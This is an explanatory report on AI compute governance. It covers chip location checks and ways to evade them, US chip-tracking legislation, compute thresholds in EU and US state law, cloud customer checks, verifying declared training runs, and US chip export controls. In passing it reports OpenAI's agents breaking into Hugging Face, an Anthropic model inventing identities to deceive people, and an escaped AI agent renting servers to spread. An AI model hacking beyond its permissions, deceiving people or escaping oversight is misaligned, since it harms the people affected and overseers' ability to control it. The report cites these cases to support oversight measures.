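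Most errors make a chip look further away than it is. Cables rarely run straight, and routers delay messages when traffic is heavy. Signing also takes time. *AI Compute Governance*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, puts this at probably under a millisecond, but every millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the circle's radius. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), which presents a protocol for proving location from internet delays, describes the usual approach of first timing machines at known places to learn how delay relates to distance. Operators can also repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, which is the one least affected by congestion.

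A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one proves very little. After a fast reply, officials "can rule out that the chip is further away", says the researcher Erich Grunewald, quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The one exception is that radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through glass, so a determined cheat with a chain of microwave towers could answer from 750 kilometres away within the same 5 milliseconds. That could matter in Hanoi, which is close to China, but hardly in Johor, which is much further away.

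### How a smuggler could cheat

A smuggler who moved the chip from Johor to Shenzhen could not hide the move by leaving a small computer behind to forward the server's messages. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the round trip takes at least 26 milliseconds, which is too slow to pass the check. To answer in time, the computer in Johor would have to sign the replies itself, and for that the smuggler would first have to extract the chip's secret key.

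Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access might manage this. They propose identifying each chip instead by tiny manufacturing differences that affect how it behaves and can't be copied to another machine. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. A registry of a million chips would be a much harder test, because even one error in 10,000 would produce 100 false matches or false alarms.

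Designs in which the chip works out its own position can also be fooled by fake servers. An engineer interviewed in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* explains that the owner of a private data centre can set up such servers next door, so that the chip calculates that it is 5 milliseconds from Google. To prevent this, the servers have to prove their identity too.

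The simplest way to evade a location check is to disconnect the chip from the internet. A chip on an isolated network can still train a model, but it can't respond to the server that checks its location. Officials would have to treat a missing response as a reason to investigate, while allowing for the many legitimately held chips that are broken, switched off or in storage. If a million chips were abroad and 1% failed to respond on a given day, officials would receive 10,000 alerts. Most would come in clusters from a few sites with a power cut or a network fault, so officials should look for whole sites that stop responding rather than single chips.

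Even a perfect location check gives no information about who is using the chips, so it would not detect a Chinese company renting chips in Johor over the internet.

### Nvidia's software and the cost

Nvidia has already built most of what the method needs. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported last December that the company had privately demonstrated an optional software update that could indicate which country a chip was in. The Decoder adds that the software uses the chips' confidential computing features, which Nvidia designed to protect customers' data, and estimates location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia presents the product, Fleet Intelligence, as a way for customers to monitor their own machines.

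An optional update will catch few smugglers, because they will not install it. Congress has argued over whether Nvidia could make it compulsory. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, says that Nvidia's own representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when asked. Foster has an interest in this account, but the existence of Fleet Intelligence supports it. The association still has a point, because nobody has yet run the system against determined smugglers, and it could be feasible without being tamper-proof.

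CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), from the budget office of Congress, expects the Commerce Department to need ten more employees at $240,000 each a year, for a total of $12 million by 2031. That is less than the price of 500 advanced AI chips. The estimate leaves out the largest expense, installing and running the trackers, because exporters of these chips already need a licence and the budget office does not count new licence conditions as a mandate on business. Ten people would also struggle to follow up many alerts in person.

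### The Chip Security Act

The act has been before Congress since May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026, according to the *Chip Security Act* page on the vote tracker wtfvote.us. In July, Senate leaders planned to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last committee chairman whose approval was needed gave it on 3 December. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill on 8 December.

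Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the defence bill includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. On 9 December, both chambers still had to hold their final votes, and the House was expected to vote within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the tracking requirements will very probably become law.

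The final tracking rules may differ from Huizenga's June text, since negotiators softened at least one of the other chip bills. Under that text, the Commerce Department would have seven months to report on possible methods and a year to issue a final rule. Every AI data-centre chip sent abroad would then need a "chip security mechanism". The department could choose among regular audits, signed statements from a trusted American operator that all its chips are accounted for, location checks by signal delay, and any other method that works. It could pick different methods for different regions or companies, and could waive the requirements if they hurt American competitiveness.

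This flexibility is sensible, but it leaves much to whoever runs the department, who could require signal checks on every chip in Southeast Asia or accept a signed statement twice a year. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long, and they are slow compared with the industry. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it could more than triple before the final rule was due.

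### Why Beijing distrusts tracked chips

On 31 July 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20, a weaker chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. Within weeks, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

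American conduct has given China some reason for suspicion. US authorities have reportedly hidden trackers in shipments of AI chips, and one alleged smuggler told an accomplice to check a delivery for them (The Decoder, *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments*). China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter. When senators moved to attach the three chip bills to the defence bill, Beijing condemned them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The American sponsors rarely present tracking as a safety measure. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said, "This is about winning the AI Arms Race" (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

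The main Chinese fear is that an American server that receives a chip's location could one day control the chip as well. Brass and Aarne themselves suggest that regulators might eventually lock down chips in forbidden places remotely. A clause in Huizenga's text, meant to calm this fear, says that nothing in the text directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch or any other feature that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. But the clause doesn't forbid the department from requiring one, so it may not reassure China. Foster intends to go further next year with a bill requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip. Officials would verify the licence before the chip could connect.

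Part of the objection suits Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to buy from Huawei anyway. Most of the chips in question also should not be in China. Washington allows H200s there case by case but not the newer Blackwell chips, so a tracker on a Blackwell chip in Johor is a problem only for someone who plans to move it. The worry about remote control is still reasonable, since no American agency would run its hospitals on Huawei chips that reported to a server in Shenzhen.

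Engineers could partly answer the objection. The tracking software could be open for anyone to inspect, with no function except signing a number, and a neutral company could run the servers and tell governments only whether each chip was in its declared country. Beijing would still get nothing in return, because the American rules would not apply to chips in the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power is. To make the arrangement mutual, Washington would have to let someone else count the chips at Colossus 2, and there is no sign that it would.

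If Beijing instead tells its companies to avoid tracked chips, they will buy more of Huawei's. Washington has no sales records or serial numbers for those chips and no key to check, so it would again have to count cooling units in satellite images.

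## Learning what the chips are used for: reporting thresholds, cloud customer checks and declared training runs

Satellites, sales records and location checks can show where chips are, but a government that wants to know what the chips are doing has to ask the people who run them. The developer knows the most, and a cloud company that rents out chips at least knows who is paying. Most reporting rules are based on the total number of operations used to train a model, because a developer can estimate this number before training starts.

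### Counting the operations

For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, a short formula is accurate enough:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. To predict the next token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Then working out how to correct each parameter takes about four more.

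Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At 6 operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The total can also be estimated from the number of chips, their speed and the training time. Meta's 16,384 H100s, running at 40% of peak speed, perform about 6.6 × 10^18 operations a second and would reach the same total in about 67 days. The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in its guidelines for developers.

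Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that comes to 3.3 × 10^24 operations. An estimate based only on the size of the published file would be 18 times too high. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, adds about two operations per parameter for every token the model generates while practising.

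Outsiders often have to guess how much compute was used to train a model. Our World in Data notes that about half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates that training Anthropic's Mythos took about 10^27 operations. The estimate assumes that roughly 200,000 H100s ran for three months using 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, the same chips would perform half as many operations in that time.

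### What the laws attach to the number

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The threshold for counting as a general-purpose model is lower, at 10^23 operations, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

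The most useful EU rule for other governments to copy is its requirement for advance notice. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the upper threshold, or of expecting that it will. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that this covers the planning stage, since developers have to reserve computing power for a large run well ahead. The Commission can therefore learn of a run before it begins. The notice must include the compute estimate and the method behind it.

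California's law, SB 53, sets a threshold ten times higher and doesn't require notice of training runs. Developers above the threshold must publish a report on each new frontier model and report serious incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state their assessments of risks from using models internally. New York has copied most of these requirements, but its law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. New York's financial regulator will write and enforce the detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

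| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Duties apply | since August 2025 | since January 2026 | from January 2027 |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | none | $500 million | $500 million |
| Notice of a planned training run | yes | no | no |
| Deadline for incident reports | depends on severity | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

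Llama 3.1 405B is above the European threshold but below both American ones. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the White House has urged Congress to override the state laws, which leaves all of them vulnerable.

A compute threshold also does not cover incidents that the rest of the law leaves out. California said that the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blames Governor Gavin Newsom for vetoing his broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

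In the United States, Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report plans to train any model with more than 10^26 operations, along with their security measures and safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

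Developers had to report clusters with a peak of at least 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. A developer with 32,000 H100s could therefore train a model with 10^26 operations in 90 days without reporting the cluster, though it would have had to report the model. The current voluntary federal arrangement covers models that are nearly ready for release. EU officials may therefore have a legal right to be told about an American company's next training run when US officials do not.

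### How fast a threshold ages

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that developers need about one-sixth as much computing each year to reach the same capability. The table applies that rate to a capability that takes 10^26 operations today and assumes a 90-day run on H100s.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 |
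| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 | 0.2 |

The compute needed for the capability would fall below California's threshold immediately and below the EU's after about 15 months. This rate is an average across many models, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill may fall more slowly. Even if it fell only threefold a year, it would be below the EU's threshold in just over two years.

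California's threshold of 10^26 operations already misses important models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released this year took fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates have typically been too high. According to a LessWrong user, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. California counts later training too, so those models don't qualify as frontier models under its law. The EU's law probably still covers them, unless they took fewer than 10^25 operations.

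Meanwhile, the largest training runs keep growing. Our World in Data puts the growth in training compute for notable models at roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the highest at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold has to rise over time if a law is meant to single out the biggest projects, but it has to fall if the law is meant to catch everyone who could build a model that helps with a biological weapon, so no single number will serve both aims for long.

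Developers can also avoid notice by spreading a training run over several sites. Four buildings with 8,000 H100s each would draw about 11 megawatts apiece and look like ordinary data centres. The laws count the whole run wherever it happens, so the developer would still have to report it, but a false report would be harder to catch. Training across sites is slow if the chips have to exchange results constantly, but researchers have found ways to let them do so much less often. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a ten-billion-parameter model on computers on three continents. By the formula, that took only 6 × 10^22 operations, so it does not prove that the method works for a frontier model.

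A developer can also use computing power after training is over. An agent that works on a problem for a week, or a thousand copies that divide it up, may succeed where a quick answer from the same model fails. None of the three laws counts those operations. Distillation also makes the total misleading, because the formula counts only the computing power the student model's developer used, not what was used to train the teacher. The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 addressed this by covering distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train, but the state dropped the clause when it adopted California's definition.

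### Can better rules save the threshold?

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold regularly. To keep pace with sixfold yearly gains, a government would have to halve it about every five months, which no legislature will do. California's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have let a state agency reset the threshold. Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology uses its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page to ask the public for views on the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law, unless Parliament or the member states object.

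Lowering the reporting threshold over time also brings in many small developers. At $2 per chip-hour, a 10^26 run on H100s costs about $140 million, and the equivalent run two years later costs about $4 million, which many start-ups and some universities could afford. A regulator might receive hundreds of reports a year and read few of them carefully.

Governments could instead regulate by the developer's size or spending. Computing power and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). A rule for any company spending over $1 billion a year would cover every Claude model, however efficiently Anthropic trained it. Spending is also easier to check than computing operations. But the rule would miss a small company that copies last year's frontier model. In *California SB 53* (2025),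 the California Legislature warns that smaller companies or models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Spending is also a poor test for a Chinese state laboratory that pays nothing for its chips.

Tested capability is the measure closest to what governments fear. But a developer can test a model only once it exists, so the results come too late to warn of a training run. Testing every small model would also be expensive, though California may try to do it. In November the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out recommendations for baseline standards that would apply to all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

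OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested something between the two. Developers would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. None would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Developers can track loss during training, and it reflects efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. Kaplan welcomes the idea and has published Anthropic's loss curve, but points out that the measure leaves out what a model learns through reinforcement learning. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text for their results to be comparable.

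Compute is probably best used as a first filter. EU law works roughly this way, since a developer whose model took more than 10^25 operations to train can argue that it is not dangerous, and the Commission can designate a smaller model by other criteria, such as its number of parameters or the size of its data set (Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* lists them). If developers above a threshold only have to fill in a short form, the threshold can be low and crude without doing much harm. Regulators can then use tests to decide which developers get the expensive duties.

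### Asking cloud companies about their customers

A cloud company knows how many chips each customer rents and for how long, so it can calculate an upper limit on the number of operations the customer ran. It usually cannot see whether the customer is training a language model or forecasting the weather, particularly if the data are encrypted.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could be used for cyberattacks. It had not finalized the rule when Biden left office. A draft of California's SB 1047 would have required anyone operating a large cluster to have written procedures for customers who rent enough computing power to train a powerful model. The state laws that followed are narrower. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that SB 53 and New York's law put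 obligations only on model developers.

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and the law forbids customers to split a deposit into smaller ones to avoid the report. A cloud reporting rule would need the same provision, because otherwise a developer could rent 32,000 chips through ten shell companies, none of which would rent enough to be reported. The threshold should apply to the total rented over perhaps 90 days by all companies with the same ultimate owner. Cloud companies would still have trouble identifying that owner, and one provider could not see what a customer had rented from another unless both reported to the same office.

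Splitting a run between providers at least slows it somewhat, but the weakness will grow because the sums involved are shrinking. A provider is sure to know a customer who spends $140 million in three months, but many customers spend $4 million.

Identity checks could also help contain an escaped AI agent, which would probably have to rent servers. If every provider confirmed that a real person held each account, the agent would have more trouble spreading, and investigators would have a name to start from. Having customers fill in a form would not be enough, since one of Anthropic's models has already invented identities to deceive people.

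Each government could adopt such checks on its own without revealing secrets to the other. Alibaba's cloud service already makes customers in China verify their identity, so the burden on Chinese companies would be modest. The two governments could then agree that each will ask its cloud companies about a suspicious account when the other sends an incident notice. Washington may prefer to use the checks to enforce export limits, in which case Beijing is unlikely to help.

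### A list of the largest runs

In a minimal exchange of declarations, each government could give the other a list, twice a year, of every training run above 10^26 operations that its developers have started or finished. The list would include each run's developer, dates and size, rounded to the nearest factor of three. It would leave out the model's design, data and test results.

Similarly, India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every 1 January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them. Neither country inspects the other's sites, and each reportedly suspected that the other's first list was incomplete. The exchange has still continued through a war in 1999 and several later crises.

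Like satellite estimates, the lists could ease or worsen the pressure to cut safety tests, depending on how large the rival's projects turned out to be. A more dependable benefit is that each country's duty desk would have a current list of developers to telephone when an unexplained agent appears.

Neither government is ready to declare its country's training runs. The United States no longer has a general law requiring developers to report their runs, so the government would have to ask them for the figures. China's regulator registers generative AI services before they open to the public, so it learns more about products than about training. The Chinese government could get the figures from its companies quickly, but a developer that had trained on smuggled chips, or on chips it rented abroad, would not want that run declared to the United States.

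American companies also object, because the size of a training run is a commercial secret. Rounding the reported figure helps a little. OpenAI and Anthropic have also recently published loss curves, from which competitors can arguably learn more about their progress than from a rounded number of operations.

Analysts can use satellite estimates to catch some false declarations. Horinger, with computing power equal to 81,000 H100s, could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% of peak speed. If Beijing declared a 10^27 run there over the same period, American analysts would know at once that the number was wrong. An undeclared run is much harder to spot. A 10^26 run would take up 40% of Horinger for 90 days but only about 3% of Colossus 2, where it could be hidden among ordinary customer work. The country with more chips can therefore hide more computing, and Beijing would surely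 raise this in any negotiation.

Kaplan's figures have made some supporters of stronger agreements pessimistic. backslashN calls them "really bad news" for proposals that rely on monitoring large clusters, since small unmonitored ones may soon be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replies that this depends on how much computing the most dangerous capabilities need. If Anthropic's larger Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and newer methods cut that to a third, a rival would still need 10^26 operations to match it. His numbers are guesses. He previously estimated that a smaller Claude model took about 50,000 H100s' worth of training, but now thinks 25,000 is more likely.

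Both may be right over different periods, because Nesov's rival gets another saving every year. Missed clusters would severely damage a treaty that caps training, since each one could be used to break the cap. They would do less damage to an exchange of lists, which sets no limit to evade. A list that covered only the largest projects would still name the developers most likely to produce something new.

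### What would make the lists checkable

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out how inspectors could verify a declared training run. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model parameters it was processing. The developer would record the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the model saved during training. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask the developer which run each belonged to. They would then repeat short stretches of training, from one saved copy to the next, to check that the record was genuine. They would also need a reliable register of chips, because otherwise the developer could train on chips they did not know about.

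Repeating a small part of the training can expose large-scale fraud. Suppose a developer saves 1,000 copies of the model during a training run of 10^26 operations, and inspectors repeat ten randomly chosen stretches between copies. That takes 1% of the original computing, or about a month on 1,000 H100s. If the developer has faked a fifth of the record, the inspectors have an 89% chance of hitting at least one false stretch. Even honest results will seldom match exactly, because chips that add the same numbers in a different order round them differently. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small discrepancies, and a clever cheat will try to keep false results within that tolerance.

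*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of verification, so that evading one does not defeat the whole system. Some rely on the chips or on separate equipment, and others on people, including whistleblowers. Network taps are among the more practical tools it considers. Chips that train a model together exchange a great deal of data, while chips that answer customers' questions can work in small separate groups, so the volume of traffic alone can suggest whether training is under way. Power sensors could also help detect training. While training Llama 3, Meta found that the power use of thousands of chips rose and fell together, with swings of tens of megawatts. An operator could disguise this pattern by running useless calculations in the gaps, but that would use more electricity.

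The layer of verification that depends on people has advanced furthest in 2026, though inside companies and without a treaty. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how it divides its computing power and plans to let outside evaluators working inside the company verify the figures. That could help the US government believe an American developer, but the Chinese government would have little reason to trust evaluators invited by an American company.

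Checks are no longer minimal once they require access to the other side's data centres or training records. To repeat part of a training run, inspectors need the data and a copy of the model, the two things a laboratory most wants to keep from a rival. A neutral building with guarded computers might protect both, but someone would have to build it and persuade each side's intelligence service that the other side had not tampered with it. A network tap reveals less, but it is still a foreign device inside a strategic data centre. China's regulator summoned Nvidia over a backdoor that nobody had shown to exist, so it would hardly welcome an American tap on the cables at Horinger. Washington is also unlikely to accept a Chinese tap at Colossus 2.

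One part of Shavit's scheme needs no access. With each declaration, a government could hand over a cryptographic hash of the training record, a short string of characters from which nobody can reconstruct the record. If Washington wanted to prove after an accident what an American laboratory had been training, the laboratory could open its record to agreed inspectors, who would recompute the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the record since the declaration. If the accident were bad enough that both governments agreed to it, the inspectors could also repeat parts of the training.

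## How export limits on chips and models work

An export limit bans sending chips, chip-making tools or AI models to particular countries or users, or requires a licence to do so. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, administers the most important ones. Its chip rules start from a number that an engineer can calculate from the product's data sheet, so the bureau can control chips without knowing what anyone is training.

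### How a chip gets its score

The number is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

Bit length is how many binary digits the chip uses for each number. Many chips run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying speed by bit length gives the same score for both. If the scores differ, the highest counts. Advertised speeds are often double the speeds used in the formula, because they assume the chip can skip half the calculations.

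Any data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China. The score is the number of trillions of operations the chip performs each second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800 (989 × 16). The H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, performs 148 trillion and scores 2,368.

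| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 threshold | Memory speed (GB a second) | Licence policy for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 0.5 | 4,000 | licence needed since April 2025, by letter |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 3.3 | 4,800 | case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 20,900 | 4.4 | 6,000 | case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 7.5 | 8,000 | normally refused |

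A buyer could get round a single threshold by combining many small chips, so the bureau also divides the score by the chip's area in square millimetres. Lighter controls begin at a score of 2,400 if this density is at least 1.6, and at 1,600 if it is at least 3.2. The H20 has an area of about 814 square millimetres and a density of 2.9. Its score is 32 points too low for the first test, and its density is 0.3 too low for the second. Its designers surely meant it to fall below both limits.

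The score ignores memory speed, although a chip running a model spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory. The H20 has only 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but 83% of its memory speed, so its score greatly understates how well it runs models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export licence after all. It used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without a published rule.

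### From a factory in Taiwan to the buyer

If Nvidia sells an H200 to a data centre in Johor, American law applies even though TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan and it may never enter the United States. This is because the foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad directly from certain American technology or software, or in a factory that depends on American equipment. Nvidia's design meets the first condition. Practically every advanced chip factory meets the second because it uses machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research.

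The rule therefore also covers chips that a Chinese company designs and TSMC makes. In May 2025 the bureau warned that even using Huawei's AI chips might break American law, because their makers had probably used American technology. A German company would take that warning seriously, but a Chinese company with only Chinese customers and suppliers has little reason to fear it.

The chip manufacturer TSMC cannot always tell what a customer's chip is for. In January 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* set out how chip factories and packaging companies should check. They must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless, for example, the bureau has approved its designer or a trusted packager confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors (Nvidia's H100 AI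 chip has 80 billion).

Whether the seller needs a licence depends on the destination and on the buyer's ultimate parent company. On 31 May 2026 the bureau reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply a company headquartered in China, wherever it receives the chips, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). The same requirement therefore applies to a Beijing company's Singapore branch as to its head office. Anyone who later resells the chip or moves it to a new user also has to follow the rules.

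Officials review an export licence application under either a "presumption of denial", which nearly always leads to refusal, or a case-by-case policy, where the decision depends on the buyer and the conditions. A government can therefore loosen its controls a great deal by switching from the first policy to the second, without changing the list of controlled chips.

The bureau can also put a company on its Entity List. Suppliers then usually need a licence to send that company anything covered by US export law, even ordinary goods, and they seldom get one. The company can still use its bank accounts and sell its own products, because a listing is not a financial sanction. Friedman and O'Casey (2024), in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, report that the bureau added 140 entities in one day in December 2024, mainly to hold back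 advanced chipmaking.

A listed company can buy through a subsidiary with another name. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its listings to any company at least half owned by a listed company, but it suspended this rule in November after Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027.

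### Chip-making tools and allied controls

China could get around limits on finished chips by making its own, so the United States also restricts exports of chipmaking machines. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added more of these machines to its controls, along with high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor.

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most important chip-making machine, the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on chips. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. Since 2023 the Netherlands has also required export licences for ASML's better machines of the previous generation, and Japan has required them for 23 kinds of chip-making equipment. The United States needs both countries' help because a Chinese factory needs only one willing supplier. Even so, Chinese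 factories have made fairly advanced chips on the older machines by printing each layer several times, though this is slower and wastes more chips.

### Four years of changing rules

The first broad rule, of 7 October 2022, applied to chips that scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia kept its fast processors, cut the connection to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the results to China as the A800 and H800. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the connection test with the density test, so both chips needed licences. Nvidia responded by designing the H20. The Bureau described the purpose of both rules as restricting China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips critical for military advantage, and did not mention accidents.

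In January 2025, days before Biden left office, his administration issued a much wider rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with easier terms for 18 close allies. Most other countries would each get an allowance of 790 million TPP over three years, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) reports that most of the rule's requirements were to apply from 15 May 2025. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

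The replacement took 18 months. Companies could not be sure which older duties still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had rewritten parts of the earlier regulations, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The May 2026 reminder resolved only some of this uncertainty. Meanwhile, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

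The rules on direct sales to China changed even more often. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, which has half the threshold score. It said in July that it would license the chip, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which scores more than three times the threshold, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government.

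### Licensing the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put Trump's H200 decision into effect on 15 January 2026. For exports from the United States to China and Macau, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a performance score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These limits are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, so officials seem to have chosen which chips to allow and then set the limits to fit them.

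An applicant has to show that the sale will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for American customers. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s in the United States, it could send up to 200,000 to China. Together, those 200,000 chips would have about two and a half times the computing power of Huawei's site at Horinger. The product must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia cannot use this route for another chip designed only for China.

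The Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users in China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no faster than the licence allows. Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States on their way to China, and they incur a 25% tariff when they enter the country. The tariff lets the US government collect its share without formally taxing exports, which the Constitution forbids.

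The bureau kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres outside China, so a Chinese company could get an H200 more easily in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur. This is an odd result for a policy meant to keep computing power away from China, though it does favour shipments that pass through an American laboratory and are subject to the tariff.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in its third quarter. If they cost around $30,000 each, that was about 80,000 chips, with roughly the computing power of Horinger. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company's forecast no longer included such sales. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that shipments have stopped. Harvey Jones, the new chair of the board, said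 that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

The halt was Nvidia's decision, and the January rule remains in force. AMD can still apply for licences, and Nvidia could resume sales without a change in the law. A government therefore cannot rely much on a company's sales forecast to predict how many chips its rival will have next year.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

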